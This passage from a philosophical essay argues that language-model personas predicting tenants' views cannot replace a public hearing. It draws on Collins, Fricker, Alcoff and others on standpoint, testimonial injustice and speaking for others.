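Adams had a strong reason to question a rule that her boss could take for granted. By breaking it, she could find out how firmly the mill would enforce it. A tenants' group that withholds rent learns about its landlord in the same way, and its members could lose their homes if they misjudge him. A persona can say that the landlord will back down without taking that risk. Collins reports that many Black women give more trust to people who have lived through something than to people who have only read about it. They distinguish wisdom from "book learning", partly because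 their survival has depended on knowing the difference.

Knowledge may not require a stake. Someone with nothing to lose may judge more calmly, and tenants can write down the results of a rent strike for others to read. A model could learn from those records that landlords usually back down in winter. But it can't find out from records alone how a particular landlord will react to particular tenants, and a standpoint consists partly of knowledge that its members are still gathering. So it seems that a model can inherit much of a well-documented standpoint but depends on the members to keep it up to date.

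### Knowing what a group thinks and speaking for it

Suppose a model has none of these shortcomings and predicts exactly what every tenant would say about a plan to demolish their building, including their reasons. To save time, the city council cancels the public hearing and questions the personas instead.

The council would have accurate information, but the tenants would still have a legitimate complaint. At a hearing, they could ask questions, bargain, refuse to agree and demand answers from named officials. A prediction that they would refuse is not a refusal. For the same reason, we wouldn't cancel an election even if a pollster could forecast the result perfectly, because voters decide who governs and a forecast only predicts their decision.

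Neuman reaches the same conclusion. He thinks a government can't fulfil its duty to consult a community by asking a model, and he calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument about the loss of disagreement in AI development also supports the tenants. If a company has people label messages as hateful or harmless and keeps only the majority's label, it can discard the judgments of those who know most about the subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher say we should assess such practices as flaws in the process, and not only by their effects on the finished system. They consider it valuable in itself to bring assumptions into the open and let people challenge them.

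Fricker's other main concept, testimonial injustice, helps explain what is wrong with cancelling the hearing. It occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In one form, people don't even ask members of some groups for their views. Fricker also distinguishes treating someone as an informant, who tells us things, from treating them as a source of information, as when we count a tree's rings to find its age. The council has used the tenants' data to treat them as sources of information. More accurate personas would give it better information about the tenants, but it still wouldn't be treating them as informants.

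If the personas are imperfect, tenants also face the risk that officials will believe a persona over a nervous tenant who contradicts it. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that people give language models more credibility than they deserve, partly because the text is fluent and seems impartial. Officials can ask the tenant to defend what she says, but nobody is accountable for the persona's statement.

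The philosopher Linda Alcoff discussed similar cases among humans in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). One concerned Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a book fair in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for Native authors to be heard, and Cameron agreed. The complaint, as Alcoff tells it, was about the books' effect, so it could have been justified even if they were entirely accurate.

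Alcoff rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because it would let the privileged ignore injustices that don't affect them and because some people can't safely speak in public. She thinks anyone who speaks for others should examine why they want to, how their own position affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and what effect their words will have. A council could ask these questions about its personas. If its motive is to avoid a difficult meeting, for example, that counts against using the personas, however well they match the tenants.

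The answers to the same questions can also support using a persona. A city that has never consulted its tenants might use one to find likely objections to a plan, then put those objections to real tenants. Neuman recommends roughly this arrangement. The persona would help officials prepare to listen, and its errors would matter less because the tenants could correct them.

Members of a group could also choose to let a model speak for them. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Te Hiku Media, whose Māori language models use text that the Māori community governs under its own licence. A tenants' association might similarly commission a persona, check its answers and withdraw it if they no longer approved. The persona's authority would then come from the tenants' permission, so they could authorise one that was sometimes wrong about them, just as they might elect a spokesman who sometimes misjudges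 the mood of a meeting. The council couldn't give that permission on their behalf, even if the persona were always right.
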